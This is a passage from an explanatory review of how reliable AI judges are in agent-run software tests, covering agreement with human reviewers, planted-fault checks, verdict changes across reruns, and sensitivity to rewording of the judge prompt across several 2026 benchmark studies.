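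*Vision2Web* (He, Hong and colleagues, March 2026) reported a similar result for another judge, GLM-4.6V. In this benchmark, models build websites from pictures of the finished pages, and the tests consist of small checks with a goal, prescribed actions and pass criteria. People reviewed 250 of these checks and found that the judge had decided 218 correctly (87.2%). The researchers attribute most of the errors to the judge's faulty reasoning and expect better models to make fewer of them. They do not report how many of the errors were false passes. Some of them worked at Zhipu AI, which makes GLM-4.6V, and they disclose this.

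When He and colleagues replaced GLM-4.6V with GPT-5-Mini, the overall score on the hardest tasks rose only from 31.4 to 31.7, partly because opposite changes again cancelled out. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell by 2.0 points, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose by 2.1. The ranking of the three models tested stayed the same, but the gap between first and last shrank from 31.6 points to 27.5.

*GLM-5* (February 2026) reports the highest agreement for a judge of web applications. Its judge is Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.5, and human experts who independently scored 130 checklist items agreed with it on 94%. Most disagreements were about visual quality, not whether a function worked. Vision2Web has a separate judge for visual quality, Gemini 3 Pro, which compares finished pages with the original pictures. Its rankings correlated at 0.66 on average with people's rankings (1 would be the same order),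 but people's rankings correlated at only 0.78 with each other. A judge's errors on visual quality are therefore hard to separate from differences in taste.

The GLM-5 Team also had the experts and the judge each rank eight models, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.857. If there were no ties, at least one model's rank must have differed by two or more places. So even a judge that agrees with people on 94% of items can rank models noticeably differently, especially if their scores are close.

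### Faults planted on purpose

Researchers can also check a judge by giving it cases whose correct verdict they already know. Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*, did this in October for MBABench-2.0, a benchmark in which AI agents build financial spreadsheets. The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, decides whether a finished spreadsheet meets each of 109 criteria. One criterion requires a single date cell to control all the time periods, so that a user can shift the whole forecast by changing it.

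For every criterion, Poeltl and colleagues made two versions of a correct spreadsheet, one that clearly met the criterion and one with an unambiguous violation that was not trivial to find. The judge graded each version three times, and 98.2% of its 654 verdicts were correct. It wrongly failed a clean version in 1 of 327 verdicts (0.3%) and missed a violation in 11 of 327 (3.4%).

This design improves on a random sample by measuring false fails and false passes separately and by testing every criterion, including those that agents rarely violate. But planted faults may be easier to find than real ones, and Poeltl and colleagues also tested the judge on 12 spreadsheets that agents had actually produced. Experts graded the spreadsheets and compared 1,152 of the judge's verdicts with their own. The judge was still 96.4% accurate, but it wrongly failed 1.8% of the criteria that were met and missed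 11.1% of the violations.

The share of missed violations therefore more than tripled, while accuracy fell by less than two points. Accuracy hardly changed because the real spreadsheets met most of the criteria. The published rates imply that only about 19% were violated, so a judge that never reported a violation would have been right about 81% of the time. In the correction formula, s − f fell from 0.96 on the planted faults to 0.87 on real work. Someone who used 0.96 to correct a score for real work would correct it too little.

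### Why the percentages are not comparable

| Study | Judge | What people checked | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GLM-5*, February 2026 | Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 130 checklist items | 94% |
| Tran and colleagues, March 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,401 steps, carried out by hand | 86.4% |
| He and colleagues, March 2026 | GLM-4.6V | 250 checks within tests | 87.2% |
| Nukrai and colleagues, October 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 300 tests, mostly from screenshots | 87.7% |
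| Tsai and colleagues, October 2026 | Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 100 samples from each of three models | 82% to 86% |
| Poeltl and colleagues, October 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,152 criteria on 12 real spreadsheets | 96.4% |

This table is not a reliable ranking of judges. Claude Sonnet 4.5 appears twice, with 94% and 86.4%, but the tasks differ, and the judge in *GLM-5* can also read the source code, while the one in Vibe Code Bench only operates the application. The 94% is based on 130 items, which gives it a 95% interval of about 88% to 97%.

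Agreement also depends on whether each verdict covers one step or a whole test, and on how many answers are allowed, since a third answer creates more ways to disagree. In the EvoWeb audit, one side answered "partial" in 26 of the 37 disagreements. Counting "partial" as a fail would raise agreement from 87.7% to 91.7% without any change in the judge.

Agreement also depends on how many tests pass. In EvoWeb's sample, people marked 71% of the runs as a full pass, so a judge that passed every run would have agreed with them 71% of the time. Outcomes in WebUIProof were more evenly spread. On interfaces by Gemini 2.5 Pro, the judge and the reviewers agreed on only 82% of samples, but the published counts correspond to a kappa of about 0.72, the same as in EvoWeb. The published figures for Vibe Code Bench, Vision2Web and *GLM-5* omit the share of passes in the samples that people checked, so kappa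 cannot be calculated from them.

The choice of cases can raise agreement further. Nukrai and colleagues would have reported 95% if they had dropped the 39 runs that they could not settle from screenshots. They had also fitted the tests to the judge beforehand, inspecting about 200 earlier runs and then excluding tests that required dragging, hovering, sliders or keyboard navigation. That is sensible for a benchmark, but the 87.7% does not apply to products that require these interactions.

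Finally, whether the judge has to operate the software also matters. In *WindowsWorld* (April 2026), Li, Li and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-Plus judge records of other agents working on a Windows desktop. Its verdicts on 518 intermediate goals had a kappa of 0.87 with the consensus of two people. A judge that only reads records cannot click on the wrong button, and a consensus removes some of the mistakes that a single reviewer makes. Both probably help explain why this kappa is higher than EvoWeb's 0.72.

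GPT-5.6 Sol is the newest judge that any of these teams compared with people. Poeltl and colleagues also regraded 303 spreadsheets with a stronger model, Claude Fable 5.1, but compared its verdicts only with those of GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable 5.1 was the one that reported a violation in 60% of their disagreements, and its scores were 1.9 points lower on average. Since GPT-5.6 Sol missed 11.1% of the violations that experts found, some of the additional reports are probably correct, but knowing how many would require human labels on the disputed criteria. He and colleagues plan to move Vision2Web to the latest models every quarter, so the benchmark will soon stop using the judge for which they reported 87.2%.

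## How much verdicts change when the same test is run again

Most of the comparisons with human testers used a single verdict from the judge, so some of the disagreements may have been due to chance. Coded tests can have the same problem, and programmers call a test "flaky" if it both passes and fails on the same code. According to *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026), an agent adds another kind of instability because its sequence of actions can also differ from run to run.

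The verdict of an agent-judged test can change because the software is in a different state, the agent takes a different path through it, or the judge decides differently on the same evidence. Researchers can't separate these causes just by rerunning the test. They have to hold part of the process fixed, for example by scoring the result with a script or by giving the judge the same record several times.

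### Small differences in the software and the path

In *GUI-HARVEST* (2026), six models each attempted 361 desktop tasks from OSWorld-Verified three times. Scripts check the results, so there is no noise from a judge. Depending on the model, 11.8% to 20.4% of the tasks scored zero in at least one run and above zero in another. Even after a clean reset, two starting screens differ in details such as the clock and notifications. Each screenshot affects the model's next decision, so a small difference can lead to a different click and then a different screen. Two of the runs were the same for four steps, diverged at the fifth and ended with opposite scores.

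Slack's *Agentic Testing* describes a 2026 trial of more than 200 runs on the company's own product. In the shorter of two workflows (15 to 20 steps), an agent created a channel, sent a message, replied in a thread and checked the result. In the longer one (25 to 30 steps), it searched for messages and moved between results, channels and threads. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, operated the browser with the automation library Playwright. It used either an MCP server, which kept a live view of the application, or the command line, which rebuilt that view at every step. Slack wrote the instructions both as prose and in a structured format, and ran each configuration 20 times. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote coded tests from the prose.

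| Approach | Failure rate, thread reply | Failure rate, search |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with the MCP server | 0% | about 12% |
| Agent with the command line | about 12% | about 20% |
| Coded tests written by a model | about 8% | about 48% |

Each of the agent's percentages combines the two instruction formats, so it covers 40 runs. On the search workflow, the two browser tools differed by only about three failed runs, which could easily be chance. Slack traced most of the command-line failures to sign-in errors, timeouts and unstable sessions rather than to the model's reasoning, so a better judge would not have prevented them.

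The command line may also have failed more often because its runs took more turns. On the search workflow, it needed about 85 turns and the MCP server about 40. If every turn had the same small chance of breaking the run, a failure rate of 12% over 40 turns would become 24% over 85, which is close to the 20% that Slack observed.

Only about 20% of the runs followed exactly the same sequence of actions, even though Slack ignored waiting steps and treated equivalent commands as the same. For example, the agent clicked on a search suggestion in some runs and pressed Enter in others. Most runs passed, so the path varied much more than the verdict. The path could matter more on broken software. If search suggestions stopped working, the test would fail when the agent clicked on one and pass when it pressed Enter.

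Azevedo, Lima and Faria (2026), in *ARIA*, ran six tests of a car's infotainment system five times each with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Of the 30 runs, 24 ended with the right verdict, four stopped without a verdict and two reported a bug in a working Wi-Fi setting. The two shortest tests needed about 18 and 26 model calls and were right every time. Two other tests needed about 41 calls, and each lost one run to an error. The Wi-Fi test, the longest at about 80 calls, passed once, reported a bug twice and stopped without a verdict twice. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that runs that reach a verdict agree with each other.

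The sixth test had a real defect, and all five runs reported it. This is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems, because in the first pass of a larger trial the same system reported bugs in 10 of the 19 working tests on which it reached a verdict. A system that reports bugs this often will often report them repeatedly on broken software, whether or not it has detected the actual defect.

### The final judgement by itself

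In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four AI judges compare the same pairs of written answers ten times. The model versions were fixed, and the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, was set to zero. On the benchmark Arena-Hard, Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped only 0.13% of its verdicts, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 flipped 5% to 10%. Gemini 2.5 Pro flipped 4.9% overall and about 40% on the items where its verdict ever changed, so its flips were concentrated in a small number of close calls. A possible cause, which Ayyagari did not test, is that cloud servers process requests in changing batches, which slightly alters the rounding in the model's calculations. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found an average flip rate of about 14% at a temperature of 1.

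Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also the judge in the March version of Vibe Code Bench. Its flip rate there may differ a lot, because choosing between two answers is a different task from checking whether a button works. But fixing the model version and setting the temperature to zero do not guarantee a repeatable verdict.

An ambiguous assertion can also make the verdict change between runs. Salva and Taguelmimt used the assertion "the term 'Course' is present 4 times", which some models took to mean exactly four times and others at least four. They also found that a single model could interpret the same assertion differently from run to run. If the word appeared five times on the page, switching between these two readings would change the verdict.

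### Predicting consistency from single steps

Salva and Taguelmimt ran their tests 20 times with each of eight open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They recorded separately whether the model correctly judged that a page was ready, navigated, and evaluated assertions. If a correct result counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of correct results. It is 0 if the model is always right or always wrong, and highest, at 0.5, if the model is right half the time.

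| Model | Readiness | Navigation | Assertions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.43 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek R1 14B | 0.21 | could not navigate | 0.29 |
| Devstral 24B | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.13 |

Assertions had the largest spread for five of the eight models. Llama 3.1 70B was the only model with a spread of about 0.15 or less in all three columns.

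Running every test many times is slow, so Salva and Taguelmimt proposed a way to predict how consistent its verdict will be:

consistency of a step = 1 − 2√(p(1 − p))

The score is 1 if the agent is always right or always wrong and 0 if it is right half the time. A step that goes right 95% of the time scores only 0.56. A check that a coded rule confirms also gets 1. Each action's score is its readiness score multiplied by its navigation score, and the test's score is the average over all its actions and assertions.

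These predictions had an average relative error of 11% when compared with the verdicts from 20 actual runs of each test on three of the models. The error was 2% for both Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 14B, but 30% for Mistral Nemo 12B, whose verdicts were often more consistent than predicted.

A likely reason is that the formula starts from accuracy, not repeatability. Suppose an agent gets the same 80% of steps right in every run. Its verdicts never change, but the formula gives it 1 − 2√(0.8 × 0.2), or 0.20. You can distinguish this agent from one that makes random mistakes only by repeating the same step.

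Averaging over the steps can cause the opposite error. If a test has five independent steps that each go right 95% of the time, the formula gives 0.56 for each step, so the average is also 0.56. But all five steps go right in only 77% of runs, and applying the formula to the whole test gives 0.16.

The good result for Qwen 3 14B is also hard to explain. With a navigation spread of 0.41, each action can score at most 0.18, so the ARTEMIS test, which has three actions and two assertions, can score at most 0.51. Salva and Taguelmimt describe the model's behaviour as highly predictable, whether right or wrong. If its verdicts were that steady, the prediction for a test like ARTEMIS should have been much too low.

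I would therefore trust a direct count of repeated verdicts, like the one in Salva's later trial, more than this measure.

### New applications and repeated judgements of old ones

When a benchmark ranks models by the software they write, verdicts also change because a model writes a different application each time. Tran and colleagues compared this variation with the judge's noise for Vibe Code Bench. Three models each built applications from the same six descriptions five times, and the judge evaluated each of the 90 applications once. The judge also evaluated a fixed set of 18 applications five times, for another 90 evaluations.

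| Model that wrote the applications | Mean score, new applications | Mean score, fixed applications | Published share due to generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19.38% ± 3.47 | 37.61% ± 0.99 | 92.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.63% ± 3.95 | 51.25% ± 1.16 | 92.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47.65% ± 5.00 | 45.71% ± 3.00 | 73.5% |

The numbers after ± are standard errors. Squaring them gives variances, which can be added, and the published shares follow from those. For Gemini 3.1 Pro:

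3.47² / (3.47² + 0.99²) = 12.04 / 13.02 = 92.5%

This slightly overstates the role of generation, because the judge also evaluated the new applications, so their variance already includes its noise. After subtracting that noise, generation accounts for (12.04 − 0.98) / 12.04, or 91.9%, of the variance for Gemini. The correction is larger for Claude Sonnet 4.6, where generation accounts for (25 − 9) / 25, or 64%, and the judge for 36% instead of 26.5%. These estimates assume that the judge is equally noisy on new and fixed applications.

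Tran and colleagues conclude that the main ranking is robust and that only near-ties should be read with caution. That seems right for large gaps. If each standard error comes from five rounds, the score from a single evaluation of Claude Sonnet 4.6's six applications has a standard deviation of 3.00 × √5, or 6.7 points. Over the benchmark's 50 applications, this would shrink to about 2.3 points, compared with less than 1 point for the other two models. In March, GPT-5.2 led Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 2 points on the leaderboard, so another evaluation of the same applications might have reversed their order.

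Repeating only the evaluation can produce a consistent score that doesn't reflect a model's usual performance. Gemini 3.1 Pro's fixed applications averaged about 38% over repeated evaluations, with a standard error of one point, but its new applications averaged only 19%. The fixed applications were apparently better than the model's usual output by chance.

Results from other benchmarks mostly show that the judge contributes less noise than the system it evaluates. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), which tests voice agents, differences between repeated conversations accounted for 40.4% to 80.4% of the variance on judge-graded measures, and the judge accounted for 5.5% to 37.5%. In the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), the variance from generating new answers was 1.6 to 3.1 times the variance from rescoring old ones.

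*MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) compared three full runs of an agent based on Kimi 2.6 with three rejudgings of fixed records from the same model. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.70 points across the full runs and 0.79 across the rejudgings. Full runs also include the judge's variation, so they should vary at least as much as the rejudgings. Three runs of each kind are too few to show whether the agent or the judge contributes more to the variation.

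### Why a suite score can be steadier than its verdicts

*Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger swings. Twelve models each worked on 60 coding tasks in three rounds, and the benchmark scored whether they followed individual rules. GPT-5.2 was involved in about 87% of the verdicts. When a model repeated a task, its best and worst scores were 15.6 points apart on average, more than the 13.7 points between the best and worst models on the leaderboard. Each round included both a new agent run and a new judgement, so these swings combine variation from both.

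The leaderboard can still be informative, because 15.6 points is the range for a single task and the leaderboard averages over 60 tasks and three rounds. The expected range of three draws from a normal distribution is about 1.7 standard deviations, so one run of one task has a standard deviation of about 9.2 points. If the tasks are independent, the average over 60 tasks in one round has a standard deviation of 9.2 / √60, or about 1.2 points, and the average over all three rounds has one of about 0.7 points.

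A suite's score can stay nearly the same between runs even when individual verdicts change. Suppose that 80 of a suite's 100 tests always give the same verdict and the other 20 pass half the time. Two runs will disagree on ten tests on average. But some tests change from pass to fail while others change from fail to pass, so the suite score has a standard deviation of only √(20 × 0.25), or about 2.2 points.

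Averaging works poorly when many verdicts change together. Suppose the sign-in session breaks in one run out of ten and causes 30 tests to fail that would otherwise have passed. That alone gives the suite score a standard deviation of 30 × √(0.1 × 0.9), or 9 points. Adding more tests doesn't help if the same share of them depends on the session. *Harness-IF* limits one form of this problem by counting one failure and leaving out the rest when a missing file causes several rules to fail.

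Some noise may still be shared between tasks. Huang and colleagues report a model-level intraclass correlation of 0.725 between rounds, meaning that 72.5% of the variance comes from lasting differences between models rather than changes between rounds. The models' scores have a standard deviation of 4.2 points, so if the correlation refers to a model's average in one round, that average varies by about 2.4 points, twice what independent tasks would produce. Huang and colleagues advise against comparing neighbouring models on a single round.

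Even when coded tests do the grading instead of a judge, a large suite is not always enough to settle small differences in score. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks graded this way. A score could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run was used, and the standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at a temperature of zero. A reported improvement of two or three points may therefore be noise.

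How much the top ranks change between repeats also depends on how noisy the judge is. In Ayyagari's experiment, the leading group of models was the same in all ten repeats when Gemini 2.5 Pro was the judge, even though its flip rate was 4.9%. With the noisier Claude Sonnet judges, the top three or top five differed in about half of all pairs of repeats.

Repeating a test cannot remove an error that the judge makes every time. Huang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 rejudge a sample of GPT-5.2's verdicts, and the two models agreed on only 62.1% of the 116 cases where both gave a clear answer. Averaging more rounds with GPT-5.2 would make the score steadier but wouldn't show which judge was right.

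## How much verdicts change when the judge prompt is reworded

Rerunning a test doesn't show how much its verdict depends on the wording of the judge prompt, because the prompt stays the same. Two people who want the same thing from a judge will rarely write the same instruction. The tests in a suite usually share one judge prompt, so wording that makes the judge stricter can change many verdicts in the same direction.

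Most of the evidence comes from judges that read texts or session records, not from agents that operate software. It therefore applies most directly to the last stage of an agent-judged test, when the model decides whether what it saw counts as a pass.

### Two wordings, each used twice

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, tested 25 judges on four tasks, using 880 items that people had already labelled. The judge decides whether a statement is factually correct, rates the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, picks the more relevant of two passages, or picks the better of two responses. Each task has five wordings of the judge prompt, and each item comes with two of them. For factuality, one wording is "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only." and another is "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO."

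The judge sees each item four times, twice with wording A and twice with wording B. This gives two agreement rates, and the rewording effect is the difference between them:

rewording effect = agreement between A and B − agreement of each wording with its own repeat

An effect of zero means that rewording the prompt changes the verdicts no more than repeating it does. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, gave the same coherence rating to 99.8% of summaries when the prompt was repeated, but only to 79.2% when it was reworded, so its effect is −0.206. The effect doesn't measure whether the answers are correct.

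| Task | Possible answers | Average rewording effect | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 1 to 5 | −0.181 | 0.026 |
| Factuality | yes or no | −0.057 | 0.012 |
| Preference | A or B | −0.045 | 0.012 |
| Relevance | A or B | −0.034 | 0.010 |

These standard errors treat the judges from one company as a cluster. Seven of the 25 judges are Qwen models from Alibaba, which probably share training data and methods, so their results are not independent. Bellibatlu and colleagues had this problem in an earlier version of the benchmark, which they withdrew. They used three Anthropic models as judges and concluded that the task matters more than the choice of judge, but with 25 judges the two matter about equally.

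All four effects still differ from zero after clustering, but only those for coherence and factuality are reliably larger than 0.02, the smallest effect that Bellibatlu and colleagues consider important in practice. They chose that threshold after seeing the first judge's results, so it carries less weight than one fixed in advance.

Coherence stands out partly because it is rated on a five-point scale, and most of the changes are between neighbouring ratings, such as from 3 to 4. When Bellibatlu and colleagues counted 4 and 5 as "high" and everything else as "low", the effect shrank from −0.181 to −0.074. It was still the largest of the four, but it fell from three times the effect for factuality to about 1.3 times. For a judge that answers pass or fail, the range from about −0.03 to −0.07 is therefore more relevant than −0.18. Two-way answers can also hide a change, because a judge can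 become less confident in a yes and still answer yes.

The averages combine judges with very different results. On coherence, the effect ranged from −0.062 for Gemini 3.7 Flash to −0.332 for Llama 3.1 8B, excluding judges that disagreed with themselves too often. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models were not consistently steadier. On factuality, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the judge in the March version of Vibe Code Bench, agreed with itself on 99.0% of statements when the wording stayed the same and 95.2% when it changed, an effect of −0.038.

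### Why a noisy judge can look insensitive

Subtracting rerun noise is necessary, since otherwise any unstable judge would seem sensitive to wording. But the subtraction has a side effect. Suppose the judge gives answer k to an item with probability p_k under wording A and q_k under wording B. Two runs with wording A agree with probability Σp_k², two runs with wording B agree with probability Σq_k², and one run of each agrees with probability Σp_k q_k. The rewording effect is then:

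Σp_k q_k − ½(Σp_k² + Σq_k²) = −½ Σ(p_k − q_k)²

Squaring makes small changes in probability much smaller. If a judge passes an item 90% of the time under one wording and 70% under the other, the probabilities of a pass and a fail each change by 0.2, but the effect is only −½(0.2² + 0.2²) = −0.04.

Suppose instead that a judge has no rerun noise, passes every item in a suite under wording A, and always fails the same 20% of them under wording B. Its pass rate also changes by 20 points, but its rewording effect is −0.20, five times as large as the noisy judge's. The noisy judge therefore looks much less sensitive to wording, even though rewording changes both suite scores by the same amount.

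The formula also shows why a test against zero is of little use here. The expected effect is negative whenever the two wordings produce even slightly different probabilities, so a large enough study will almost always detect a negative effect. The comparison with 0.02 is more informative.

One of the DeepSeek judges gave the same coherence rating on 63.0% of repeats and 62.8% of rewordings. The measured effect of rewording was therefore only −0.002, even though more than a third of the judge's ratings changed whether or not the prompt was reworded. Because such small effects can be misleading, Bellibatlu and colleagues leave a judge out of a task's average if it repeats its own rating less than 90% of the time. This removes 11 of the 98 combinations of judge and task. Keeping them would change the coherence average from −0.181 to −0.158.

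In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reversed the numbering of rating scales, so that "5 = Excellent" became "1 = Excellent", and converted the answers back before comparing them. After they subtracted the variation between reruns, agreement fell in 34 of 35 combinations of judge and benchmark. On summaries, Gemma 4 31B repeated its rating 97.7% of the time but lost 16.9 points of agreement when the scale was reversed. GPT-5.4 was less consistent, repeating its rating 86.2% of the time, but lost only 4.2 points.

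Kim and colleagues present this as a fourfold difference between two judges that look equally good before the subtraction. Some of that difference is probably real. But GPT-5.4's self-agreement is below the 90% that Bellibatlu and colleagues require, so its small loss may partly reflect how often it changes its rating even when the prompt stays the same.

### The same judge inside an agent harness

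Agent-judged tests run in a harness, the program that manages a model's prompts and tools. To see whether the harness matters, Bellibatlu and colleagues repeated their experiment using the same items and wordings, but ran Claude Haiku 4.5 inside a harness instead of calling it directly.

| Task | Self-agreement, direct | Self-agreement, harness | Agreement across wordings, direct | Agreement across wordings, harness | Effect, direct | Effect, harness |
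|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 1.000 | 0.910 | 0.956 | 0.900 | −0.044 | −0.010 |
| Coherence | 0.998 | 0.684 | 0.792 | 0.560 | −0.206 | −0.124 |
| Relevance | 0.990 | 0.829 | 0.930 | 0.800 | −0.058 | −0.029 |
| Preference | 0.965 | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.869 | −0.081 | −0.012 |

(For relevance and preference, the effect uses only one of the two orders in which the judge saw each pair, so it can differ slightly from the difference between the columns.)

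In the harness, the measured effect of rewording was 40% to 86% smaller than through direct calls, but the judge was less stable on every task. On coherence, it gave the same rating under both wordings 56% of the time there, compared with 79% through direct calls. The effect looks smaller because the judge's agreement with itself on the same wording fell even further than its agreement across wordings.

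It is unclear which part of the harness caused this, because using it changed at least two other conditions. The harness sent items in batches of fifty and did not let the researchers set the temperature. The judge also did not operate any software. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a judge will be as consistent inside a testing agent as in direct calls. Two newer Anthropic models that ran only in the harness were also much less consistent on coherence (62% and 85%) than on factuality (97% and 99%), so the harness seems to reduce consistency more when the question is already hard to settle.

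### Pass or fail verdicts on what agents did

In the experiment closest to an agent-judged test, judges read records of AI agents at work and decided whether each agent behaved safely. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, kept the records fixed and rewrote the safety policy in the judge prompt. Some rewrites changed the sentence structure, some replaced words with synonyms, and some moved the exceptions from the individual rules to a separate section at the start. They also ran the original prompt three times to measure how often verdicts changed without any rewording, and subtracted that rate from the share of verdicts that changed after a rewrite.

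For comparison, they also switched from a strict policy to a lenient one, which should change some verdicts.

| Judge | Rerun noise | Extra changes, all equivalent rewrites | Extra changes, exceptions moved | Changes from strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% | 35.0% |
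| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

The figures reported by Weng and colleagues show that judges clearly follow the content of the policy, and that wording has a smaller effect. The lenient policy changed at least four times as many verdicts as the equivalent rewrites did, and almost all of the changes it caused went from unsafe to safe, as they should. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that judges react to real changes in policy and to mere rewrites with comparable strength.

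Rewriting the policy moved between 2.9% and 7.4% of the records across a pass/fail threshold, which could decide a close comparison. Ambiguous records do not explain the effect, because the share was still between 2.7% and 6.5% for the four smaller judges on records with a clear answer. In one such record, an agent had correctly refused an illegal request. The judge called this unsafe in every run with the original policy and safe after the exceptions had moved. The second verdict seems correct, so rewording does not always make verdicts worse.

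GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the five judges, shows no extra verdict changes when the prompt is reworded. This is encouraging because Poeltl and colleagues used the same judge for spreadsheets. But the two judges with the smallest rewording effects also have the most rerun noise, and subtracting that noise would produce this pattern even if they were somewhat sensitive to rewording. One frontier judge is also too few to show that stronger models in general are unaffected.

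Even text unrelated to the policy can change verdicts. When Weng and colleagues added version numbers and notes about a review committee to the judge prompt, 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts changed. Most went from safe to unsafe, so the changes would not cancel out in a suite score.

How much a judge's verdicts change with rewording can depend on the prompt being reworded. Of the four cheaper judges, GPT-5.4 mini was the least affected by rewording under the first safety policy and the most affected under a second. A published ranking of judges by steadiness is therefore of little use to a team unless the team's prompt is similar to the one tested.

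### Five wordings and a much larger effect

*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) reports far less stable verdicts. The researchers, from the freelancing company Upwork, had Claude 3 Opus write four new versions of each existing judge prompt. For example, it reworded "Is the response understandable?" as "Is the response in the above conversation clear and easy to comprehend?" The researchers combined 33 pairings of dataset and judging task with five models and five wordings, for a total of 825 conditions.

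Agreement was measured with Fleiss' kappa, a relative of Cohen's kappa for more than two sets of verdicts, and compared with two baselines. When a model received the same prompt five times at a temperature close to zero, kappa was 0.89. When people scored answers using the reworded prompts as instructions, kappa was 0.80, which presumably includes ordinary disagreement between people. Across the five wordings, the models' kappa was far below both baselines. The paper's text gives it as 0.24, but the results listed by judging task average 0.40.

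The loss varied by task. GPT-oss-120B had a kappa of 0.85 when it checked answers against a reference, and Kimi K2.5 reached 0.90 when it checked whether answers followed from the evidence. Judgements of a conversation's overall quality were much less stable, with an average kappa of 0.26. This suggests that verdicts may be more stable for tests with concrete expected results, since checking "The second post is above the first" is closer to checking an answer against a reference than to rating the quality of a conversation.

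Rerunning a judge with the same prompt can produce as much disagreement as rewording the prompt. At a temperature of 0.7, repeating an identical prompt gave a kappa of only 0.39, about the same as the average for five different wordings at a temperature near zero.

Subasic and colleagues also checked whether the wording changes how models rank, by having a judge score four models under each of the five wordings. When the judge assessed whether answers to reading questions were correct, 43.3% of rank positions changed between wordings, and GPT-4o placed anywhere from first to third. When the judge rated everyday conversations from 1 to 10, the ranking never changed.

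This is the reverse of the pattern for individual verdicts, where the 1-to-10 ratings were among the least stable and the correctness ratings among the most stable. The two patterns can differ because a ranking depends on the differences between models. If a new wording makes the judge give every model a 7 instead of an 8, every rating changes but the order does not. If four models are almost equally good at reading questions, a few changed verdicts are enough to reorder them. Some of the reordering may also be noise between runs, because the ranking experiment has no comparable figure for repeating the same prompt.

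No wording was clearly better than the others. On three datasets with human ratings, the best wording's scores had a correlation with those ratings only 0.00 to 0.02 higher than the default's. Different wordings produce different verdicts on individual items but are about equally good overall, so searching for a single best wording would probably not solve the problem, and averaging over several is more promising.

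*The Coin Flip Judge?* describes a smaller experiment that used majority votes instead of single verdicts. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, compared pairs of answers to ten questions, 20 times with each of two prompts. The majority verdict differed between the two prompts in 5 of the 20 combinations of model and question. When the same prompt was repeated, setting the temperature to zero lowered the flip rate from about 14% to 2.8% for one model and 7.9% for the other.

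Variation between repeated runs probably does not explain all five changes. According to the same study, a majority of 20 votes matches the majority of 50 votes about 97% of the time, so two such 20-vote majorities from the same prompt should disagree in about 6% of cases, or roughly 1 in 20. But 5 of 20 is a very rough estimate, with a 95% interval from about 11% to 47%. The answers in each pair were also chosen to be close in quality, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so verdicts would probably change less often for software that clearly works or clearly doesn't.

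### Why the estimates differ

A drop in kappa from 0.89 to 0.24 can't be compared directly with a rewording effect of −0.057 because the two are on different scales. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same verdict on 95.2% of factual statements under two wordings. Half of those statements were true, so chance agreement is about 50% and kappa is about 0.90. If the judge had answered yes to 90% of the items under both wordings, the same 95.2% agreement would give a kappa of 0.73.

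Chance correction also explains why two studies seem to disagree about scales. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that a five-point scale makes verdicts less stable than a two-way choice. Subasic and colleagues report a lower kappa for yes-or-no judgements (0.21) than for wider scales (0.28). But before the correction, their yes-or-no tasks also had more identical verdicts (32% against 14%). A judge has fewer ways to change a yes-or-no answer, but more of the agreement could be due to chance.

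Their results for yes-or-no tasks are still hard to reconcile with each other. The default wording matched the consensus of the five wordings 94.7% of the time, which seems too high if only 32% of verdicts were identical. This discrepancy doesn't undermine the conclusion that wording affects these judges, but it makes the size of the effect on yes-or-no verdicts less certain than the precise figures suggest.

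Only some measures of change depend on the number of wordings compared. Suppose that each of four new wordings independently changes 5% of the original verdicts. The original agrees with any one of them on 95% of items, but all five agree on only 81%. Fleiss' kappa averages over pairs, so adding wordings does not cause a similar drop. Adding wordings does widen the range of ranks a model can get, which is one reason GPT-4o's range from first to third looks large.

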